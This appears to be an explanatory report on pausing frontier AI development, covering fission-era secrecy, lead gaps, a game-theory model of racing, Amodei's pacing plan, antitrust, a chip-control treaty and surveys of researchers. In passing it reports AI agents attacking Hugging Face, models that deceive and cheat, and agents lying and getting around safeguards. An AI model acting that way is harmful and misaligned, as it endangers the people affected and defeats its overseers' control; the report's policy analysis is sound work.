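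Some defectors would mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider several groups that all want the best outcome for everyone but have to guess whether an action would be harmful. If any group can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all, and its estimate is the most likely to be too optimistic. The problem gets worse as the number of groups grows. A company that sincerely believes it can control superintelligence could therefore end a halt that every other company thinks is necessary.

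The proposed remedy is for each group to give weight to the others' restraint, or to follow a collective decision. If 20 groups each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a system safe, and all of them obeyed a majority vote, the chance of a wrong decision would be less than one in a billion. AI companies would do much worse, because they look at similar evidence and all profit from an optimistic answer. A vote also would not stop a group that knows the danger and carries on for money or power.

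### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Physicists faced the problem of a single defector when only a few laboratories mattered. In January 1939, chemists in Germany reported evidence that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, the reaction could sustain itself and perhaps power a bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong group in Paris, and raised the possibility of keeping such results out of the journals so that Nazi Germany would not learn of them.

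Joliot's group found the extra neutrons and published the result in *Nature* on 18 March. Physicists at Columbia University, including Szilard, had also found the neutrons but had asked their journal to hold the papers back. At the end of March, Szilard's circle again asked the French to keep further results private. The French replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work. On 22 April they published an estimate that each split released about 3.5 neutrons. By then the Columbia physicists had given up waiting and published as well. Within a week of the April paper, physicists in Germany had written to their government about nuclear explosives, and officials in Berlin had met to discuss uranium.

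Joliot had ordinary reasons to refuse. He believed in open science, credit would go to whoever published first, and a private letter from one physicist could not assure him that every other group would keep quiet.

Controls on publication worked better in 1940, after the war had begun. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, organised a committee under the US National Research Council, and journal editors sent it papers on fission before printing them. Authors still took part voluntarily, but they now had a common procedure, and the journals recorded when each withheld paper had arrived, which protected the author's claim to the discovery. Enrico Fermi's finding that pure graphite would suit a reactor stayed secret. Physicists in Germany measured graphite themselves, got a misleading result and relied on scarce heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much this slowed their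 work.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans and British had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The secrecy also never slowed the research. The governments that physicists had alerted to the possibility of a bomb went on to build it, so scientists who ask a government to take a danger seriously can't be sure that it will choose restraint.

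### How far the followers trail

The gap between the leaders and the next group limits how long a partial halt can delay the first dangerous system. If the leaders stop for *T* months and the next group is *g* months behind and continues at its usual speed, the delay is *T* or *g*, whichever is smaller. For example, if the United States is six months ahead, a five-year American halt delays that system by six months.

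Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Epoch's index shows a similar gap between the American companies, with Claude Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra equal to about four months of progress. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put the American lead over the nearest Chinese company at around six months. They thought that if both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

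| Who stops | Who catches up | Most that the halt can gain |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | Another American company | A few months |
| All American companies | A Chinese company | About 6 to 12 months |
| All American and Chinese companies | The next closest developer | About two years |

These limits are rough. Followers copy published methods, train on the leaders' output and hire their staff, so they would probably slow down if the leaders stopped. But researchers who opposed the halt might leave to join the followers. Companies also don't release some of their models, so comparisons of released models can understate a lead.

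Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a separate difficulty. Axios reported in July that American companies and policymakers saw Chinese open-weight models catching up and spreading advanced abilities beyond anyone's control. Nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have copied it. A halt could stop companies from releasing better models, but anyone who defied it would start from the best model already in circulation.

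A government can lengthen a halt by widening its companies' lead over foreign rivals. Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports while it negotiates with China. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei backs three bills in Congress for this purpose. Such controls would provide more time only if the leading companies used the longer lead to slow down, and they may also make China less willing to agree to a joint halt.

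### Chinese scientists

Some of China's most senior AI scientists publicly support limits on AI. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and signed a statement on red lines that AI systems should not cross. It said that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and Western researchers now want a similar restriction. The Chinese signers included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu who had moved to Tsinghua.

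The views of the people who build China's leading models are harder to know. The Beijing signers were mostly academics and heads of institutes, and AIWI's anonymous survey of lab staff covers only Western companies. Speaking out is also riskier in China, so silence from staff at DeepSeek or Alibaba is weak evidence of what they think. Their employers' plans are clearer. Shortly after the 2025 statement on superintelligence, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

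The scientists who signed in Beijing can tell their own government about the danger in terms it trusts and help foreign colleagues work out which limits both sides could check, but they can't commit Chinese companies to anything.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) used game theory to argue that whether a state is better off racing, regardless of what its rival does, depends on how bad it thinks losing control of AI would be. Critics of a moratorium often assume that racing is always the better choice.

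Their model has two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, and each chooses to race or to pause. There are three possible outcomes for a state:

- It wins the race safely, which is worth 1.
- Its rival wins safely, which is worth 1 − *W*. Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- Somebody loses control of the system, which costs both states *C*.

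In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk but slows a state down, so its rival is more likely to win. *C* measures the harm of a catastrophe relative to the harm of losing to a rival, and it can be greater than 1 because human extinction would be worse than losing. The model also includes the gap in capability between the states and their uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

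A simplified version with invented odds shows how the condition on *C* arises. Two states are equally capable, and *W* = 1. If both race or both pause, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time. Catastrophe can happen only if the winner raced.

When both pause, each expects 0.5. A state that breaks the pause expects 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). Neither has a reason to break it if

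0.5 > 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which means *C* > 1.96.

So a joint pause can hold if each state thinks that losing control would be at least twice as bad as winning would be good. Against a rival that races, a state expects a payoff of 0.1 − 0.135*C* if it pauses and 0.425 − 0.15*C* if it races, so pausing alone is better only when *C* is above about 22.

| How bad each state thinks losing control would be | What happens | Name in the model |
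|---|---|---|
| *C* below about 2 | Both race | Preemption |
| *C* between about 2 and 22 | Each will pause if it trusts the other to pause | Trust |
| *C* above about 22 | Each pauses whatever the other does | Safe Harmony |

When the states are unequal, there is a fourth possibility, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The Frontrunner is likely to win anyway and pauses out of caution, while the Laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

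The middle row of the table matters most for diplomacy. There, both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but they keep racing because each fears the other will cheat. Researchers considering a conditional pledge face the same assurance game. Inspections would reassure states, just as a public count of signatures would reassure researchers. A smaller prize also helps. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7 because the loser would still share in the benefits, the threshold for a joint pause falls from about 2 to about 1.1.

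The model's assumptions are weak in several places. Roussel and colleagues took the 15% risk from surveys of researchers who disagree widely. If the risk is 5% instead, the threshold in the example rises from about 2 to about 8. The choice in the model is also all or nothing, while real governments can race a little more slowly or pretend to pause. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, with no risk. In a real moratorium, nobody would get superintelligence for years, which makes pausing less attractive to a government that wants the benefits soon.

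A model with only two states also leaves out third countries and companies, which could break a pause that both states wanted. Nor is either state a single decision-maker, since its leaders may care more about the next election or the stock market than about the national interest. Axios estimated in July that roughly 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI.

The model's results depend on how bad leaders believe a loss of control would be, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is strengthening. They cite open letters and a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, which is indirect evidence of what leaders in Washington and Beijing think. They acknowledge that there seems to be little room for a moratorium at present, and that states might fail to agree on one even when it would serve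 them, because they could not verify compliance. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Still, the model counters the claim that self-interest rules out a pause, and it gives a clear role to scientists, who are best placed to tell governments how large the danger is.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September 2026, is the most detailed plan from the head of a frontier company. Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

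He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone how to control stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers with more time could now learn something from them. His plan had three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models, as well as the finished models.
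2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law requires it.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which is to place independent evaluators inside the company. Amodei took the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. The evaluators matter for any later agreement because a rival is more likely to slow down if someone independent can confirm that Anthropic has done so.

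Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. But if American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, the plan's second step can't provide that much time unless export controls widen the lead. The full benefit would depend on the third step, which he thought might be much harder.

Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out on 30 November and proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit is the 60-to-90-day waiting period, which a government agency could lengthen. The government could also block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside the company. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for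 harm caused by its negligence.

In the same essay, Amodei disclosed Anthropic's six-week training delay and its 14-day waiting period. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported both that day. The company had postponed the training run from November to January, mainly to better protect the model's files against theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

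In November, Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks without waiting for other leading developers to slow down. This is notable because in June it had said that it expected to slow down if they verifiably did the same. Forecasters expect the delay to put off dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Six weeks is about as much as a company with a lead of only a few months can give up, so the delay is a poor guide to what Anthropic would do if safety required a year's delay.

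### How rivals responded

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly expressed broad agreement with the September essay on the day it appeared. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements and said the companies could start before they had a law or an antitrust exemption.

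Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes his advice at a conference three days later to "run as fast as you can." Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the race, so it would lose from a slowdown whichever company was ahead.

The agreement committed the others to little, since none of them had promised to give up a particular model or pause for a set number of months. But a chief executive who has publicly accepted the need to slow down can't easily tell worried employees that the idea is absurd.

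### What antitrust law lets companies agree

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. On 18 September, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed, mostly through the public exchange on 12 September, to slow down, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

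*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cited the July statement on pacing as an early sign of coordination. They object to private agreements between rivals, but not to a company deciding on its own to slow down or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

Public replies on social media are weak evidence of an agreement, particularly when nobody named a date or a limit. But the case should worry anyone organising a pledge. If lawyers can use a petition to the government as evidence, a promise by staff at seven rival companies to stop on the same day could be much stronger evidence. American law gives employees some protection from antitrust claims when they act together in a labour dispute, though a court might not treat a halt to protect the public as a labour dispute.

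Amodei had expected the difficulty and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Earlier in 2026, senators had tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

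Critics of big technology companies were just as suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown that kept companies in their current ranking would benefit the leaders. The companies could answer it more easily if they accepted limits that also hurt them, such as a cap on their own research computing, and let outsiders attend the talks.

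Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. But many wanted government guidance, such as business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Another expert warned that the Supreme Court's ruling on the engineers' code may prevent agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition at all.

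Antitrust guidance could cover agreements to share test results or report incidents. It would probably not be enough for an agreement to stop building better products, which restrains competition much more directly. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem because the companies would not need an agreement with one another.

### The US government's position

The Trump administration chose self-regulation. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord has four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei called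 it "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord officially approves embedded evaluation, the first step of Amodei's plan. But the accord sets no capability limits or penalties, so it would not stop a company from continuing development during a halt. Trump had also dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

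President Trump took the same position abroad, telling the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The day before, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had declared that AI must stay under human control. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing", and Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards.

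The administration did agree with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei praised. The hotline does not restrict anyone's AI development, but the two governments could use it to discuss a suspected breach if they ever agree on a limit.

Countries without frontier companies have some power because they control access to their own markets. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, urged every government to exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. A company might ignore a ban in one small country, but it would find it hard to give up all of Europe. Market bans would work better against companies that sell to the public than against a secret project or a free open-weight model.

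### A treaty on chips and research

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI would cover most of the actors that a professional norm cannot. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and sit on its executive council, which other powerful states could join later. The treaty would stay in force, possibly for decades, until developers could build superintelligence safely.

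The draft sets two compute limits for training:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

Scher and colleagues set a low upper limit on training because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and because algorithms keep improving. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit.

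To enforce the limits, governments would find the world's AI chips and put them under supervision. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, mandatory reports, data on electricity use and inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the larger facilities, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some inspectors.

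This is practical because few companies make advanced chips and a frontier training run needs thousands of them. In the calculation at the start of this section, controlling chips reduces the number of groups that could defect, and sanctions make each one less likely to try. The draft provides for export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and allows members to disrupt a superintelligence project if necessary. Such disruption could lead to a military conflict between nuclear states if the project belonged to one of them.

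Research is much harder to supervise than chips. A researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard and test it on a few processors. The draft bans research that advances towards superintelligence, as well as research that would make the treaty harder to verify. It relies on interviews, whistleblowers and other methods to check that researchers comply.

Interviews could work in a field where relatively few people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could ask them what they were working on, compare colleagues' answers, and investigate when a well-known researcher stopped publishing or moved to an unexplained job, much as Flyorov suspected a secret bomb project when physicists stopped publishing on fission. But such a system would need strict limits, because a government could use it to watch scientists it disliked.

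Whistleblowing depends more on what scientists believe. People who regard the forbidden work as a serious wrong are more likely to report it than people who see the ban as foreign interference. A professional norm against the work would give scientists a reason to report it, and a treaty would give them legal protection if they did. Without the norm, few people inside the laboratories would report violations of the treaty.

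Automation may weaken this check. If a handful of people direct thousands of AI agents, inspectors have fewer people to interview, and there are fewer who might talk. Inspectors could read the agents' records instead, provided the company had kept them unaltered.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, risking leaks of sensitive information through inspections, hurting industry and financial markets, and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist yet, and they propose to build up to it in stages.

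### Whether a full pause is feasible or desirable

Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful companies can make the risks very small. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely.

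Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead over China allows. The project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the project would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind, while trying to slow China down.

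The two sides disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence. A slowdown led by democracies might provide much of the time if a year or two is enough, but only an agreement that includes China could provide ten years. Nobody has good evidence for either figure, and Amodei and Lifland both have reasons to prefer their own. Amodei runs a company that, according to Basu, hopes to sell shares at a valuation above $2 trillion, and Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, has argued for a long slowdown.

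Roussel and colleagues quote a critic at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, who wrote that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a good objection to a long American halt, but it has less force against Lifland's proposal, in which the United States would pause while it was still ahead and could resume if talks failed. A three-month pause would use up between a quarter and a half of a lead of 6 to 12 months. The proposal's weakness is that Chinese negotiators might draw out the talks until the American lead was nearly gone.

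Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei doesn't do enough to show that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he says, it is unclear why the United States would still control it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the fear of losing keeps both sides racing, so a joint pause is easier to sustain if the winner's advantage is smaller than Amodei thinks.

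Mowshowitz criticizes Amodei's strategy of having Anthropic lead the field so that rivals will copy its safety practices. Anthropic's success also pushes those rivals to build more capable models. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because even Anthropic's safety standard is far too low for superintelligence. He does agree with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

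History gives some support to each side. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued that people underestimate how often states give up powerful technologies, because they forget the weapons that nobody built. States began or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a weapon. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust", and Edward Teller's design for a 10-gigaton bomb was never built.

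But Maas also found that AI lacks many of the features that made restraint easier. States gave up projects that needed many years of work before they produced anything useful, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. AI earns money at every stage, and many companies own parts of it. Public opinion has changed the most since he wrote in 2022, when few people outside the field had heard of superintelligence.

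## Scientific consensus as a ground for starting and ending a pause

Governments are more likely to back a halt if scientists agree that one is needed. But "AI researchers agree" can mean that they think the risk is serious, that they think a halt is the right response, or that they think a particular system is safe. Campaigners have sought each kind of agreement separately. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published an open letter to show that experts took the risk of extinction seriously. The Future of Life Institute called for a halt in its letter that year, and in its 2025 statement it made agreement about safety a condition for ending one.

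### Agreeing about the danger but not the response

Two researchers can agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether to halt its development. Suppose both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. One expects a halt to cut it to 5%. The other expects a halt to raise it to 12%, because careless companies would carry on after careful ones stopped.

Dean Ball criticised the 2025 call for a prohibition, saying it lacked a plan. But he also wrote, in an essay that Axios quoted in September 2026, that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act". The same article gave the Trump administration's objection to a pause as "the Chinese won't pause", which is a claim about China rather than AI.

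Opinions about a halt also depend on how many groups people expect to be able to build frontier AI. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts about 2035. About 46% expected a few actors to still control frontier AI, and 54% expected it to have spread to dozens of states and other groups. People who expect it to spread have good reason to doubt that a halt would last, however dangerous they think AI is.

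A survey can ask people both how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that 61% of the national security practitioners it surveyed thought the chance of an AI catastrophe had reached the highest level they would accept while continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Few surveys of AI researchers ask for that limit, so a researcher's estimate of, say, a 5% chance of catastrophe doesn't show whether that researcher wants to stop.

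Whether a particular system is safe is a separate question that depends on evidence about that system. A researcher who worries about AI in general may still be satisfied with the tests of one model. For self-improving systems, researchers may not know what evidence to ask for. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the field lacks clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. Irving (2026) fears in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that the answers will come too late, and puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

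### What 549 physicists thought of missile defence

A count of signatures can be misleading, as the pledge against missile defence research shows. About 6,500 scientists had signed it by May 1986. A rival group of about 90 scientists backed the programme, and the group's spokesman told senators that thousands more agreed with them. Nobody could tell from either list what physicists who had signed nothing thought. Staff at industrial and government laboratories had little control over where their funding came from, so for them signing the pledge could have amounted to a promise to resign.

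The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, therefore paid a polling firm to telephone 549 physicists. The pollsters picked them at random from the directory of the American Physical Society and talked to each for about 25 minutes. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* gives the results:

| Part of the programme | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
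| Basic laboratory research | 77% | 21% |
| Testing | 43% | 49% |
| Deployment | 23% | 62% |

The pledge's signers refused to do the research, but more than three-quarters of physicists favoured laboratory research, so a professional norm against it would have set the signers against most of their colleagues. Most physicists opposed deployment, however, so a norm against putting the system into space would have had majority support in 1986.

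The poll showed no consensus on testing. The six-point gap was within the margin of error, which is about eight points for a sample of 549, so physicists may have been evenly divided. By contrast, 83% agreed that the Soviet Union could develop effective countermeasures. Opposition was strongest among those who said they knew most about the programme. The results are also hard to attribute to party politics, since 47% of the physicists approved of Reagan's general performance.

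That spring, William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, polled all 1,505 members of the National Academy of Sciences who lived in the United States. He opened his letter by calling the programme "doomed to failure" and told members that he would use their answers to lobby Congress. Of the 530 who replied, 461 were against the programme and 20 were for it. The opponents were 87% of those who replied, but only 31% of those he had written to.

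### Four ways to look for a consensus

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | Named people care enough to sign | Nobody knows how many refused |
| Random-sample survey | What share of a defined group holds a view | Many people don't answer, and wording affects those who do |
| Literature review | What published research supports | It is slow and misses what companies keep private |
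| Appointed panel | What experts can agree on after studying the evidence | Whoever picks the members influences the result |

Petitions are good at starting a debate, and the eleven biologists of 1974 didn't poll their field before asking it to stop. But a petition is poor evidence that a whole profession would accept a rule.

Literature reviews suit subjects in which many groups measure the same thing over decades, such as the climate. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, points out that Svante Arrhenius first estimated global warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before a scientific consensus emerged. AI changes too fast for this kind of review. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools seemed to make software developers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because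 they didn't want to risk having to work without AI.

Cotra still thinks a consensus could form in time, because rapid progress also produces evidence quickly. People used to argue about whether anyone would let AI agents run unsupervised on the internet, and now there are thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. She doesn't expect evidence as strong as the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but thinks it could be strong enough to justify serious technical standards.

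### What surveys of AI researchers have found

For years the standard source was the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group concerned with existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). The group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 15% replied. The median estimate of the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%, or 10% when the question was worded differently.

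Critics of AI Impacts' survey objected that asking about extinction makes it seem more plausible. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part. If many sceptics did the same, the results would overstate how worried researchers are. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk, that it paid people to answer, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. People who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median estimate of 5%, so that figure can't have come from committed worriers.

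These answers are good evidence of what the participants think, but most of the people invited did not take part. If 15% of a profession replies and 90% of them agree with a statement, the true level of agreement could in principle be anywhere from 13.5% to 98.5%. The real error is probably far smaller, but researchers who want to base a moratorium on a survey would need a much higher response rate.

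Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a talk at Harvard were asked nearly the same question beforehand. Their average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, and AI had also advanced since the 2023 survey.

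The newest large survey with full published methods is from University College London (UCL) and is reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The analysed responses came from 4.3% of those invited, which explains why AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%.

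When asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of respondents named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Another 4% named alignment and control. Including answers about advanced AI, human disempowerment and unspecified safety fears brings the total to at most 12%, since one answer could count under several headings.

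The UCL result doesn't contradict the 2023 survey, because researchers can take a 5% chance of extinction seriously without making it their main worry. It also can't show how many researchers would consider such a risk acceptable.

Researchers were fairly positive about AI. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, 33% thought they were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. Yet about four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. Evidently, many people who like the technology don't want it rushed. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits.

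Researchers who believed artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks) was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, against 1% of those who didn't). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Convincing researchers that very powerful AI is coming may therefore create both supporters and opponents of a moratorium.

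The UCL team collected its answers in June and July 2024, before models that reason at length were available. The survey that Sandle reported is more recent, but researchers still lack an up-to-date benchmark for beliefs about extinction. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the answers of 241 AI models with answers that human researchers gave in 2023. The models' answers can't replace a new survey, because models are trained on what people have written.

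More precise survey questions would also help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces a question Severin Field put to AI experts about when to build AGI. The choices were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. "Slowing or stopping" combines people who want very different things, and anyone deciding on a moratorium needs to know how many chose each option.

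### Reports by appointed panels

Panels can study and debate the evidence before they answer. The main example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts helped write. The 2026 edition describes broad agreement that AI abilities are advancing quickly and that current safeguards are imperfect, but wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI. It makes no policy recommendations.

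In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 members, who must declare their interests. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, so it can help establish how serious the risk is but does not decide whether a halt is the right response. That makes it easier for governments that disagree about a halt to support the panel, but it also means that campaigners can't cite the panel as having endorsed one.

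A Delphi study is a cheaper kind of panel. Experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between, so they can reconsider without arguing with a famous colleague. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method with 272 experts, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Of those who gave an employer, 45% worked at universities and only 4% at frontier AI companies. Of those who gave a region, about 79% were in North America or Europe and 8% in Asia. These experts know the subject well, but the group probably underrepresents people who think AI risk is a distraction, since they are unlikely to have spent two years working on it.

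Even well-chosen experts can agree and be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a panel's predictions of how well AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed.

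### The case against a consensus on danger

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but disagrees with them about the danger. In October 2025, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that large language models were overrated and heading for a technological dead end, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. He also called it "intellectually dishonest" of Dario Amodei to warn about AI while building it. If LeCun is right about the technology, halting the largest training runs would deprive people of useful products without preventing any harm. The danger, if any, would come later from a different method, which a limit on training compute might miss.

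Others shared his view. In the AAAI survey of 475 people, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But progress since then has been faster than experts expected, and Claude models now lead a quarter of Anthropic's research. This doesn't prove that current methods can reach superintelligence, but it makes it risky to count on them stalling, especially because today's systems could help researchers find the method that replaces them.

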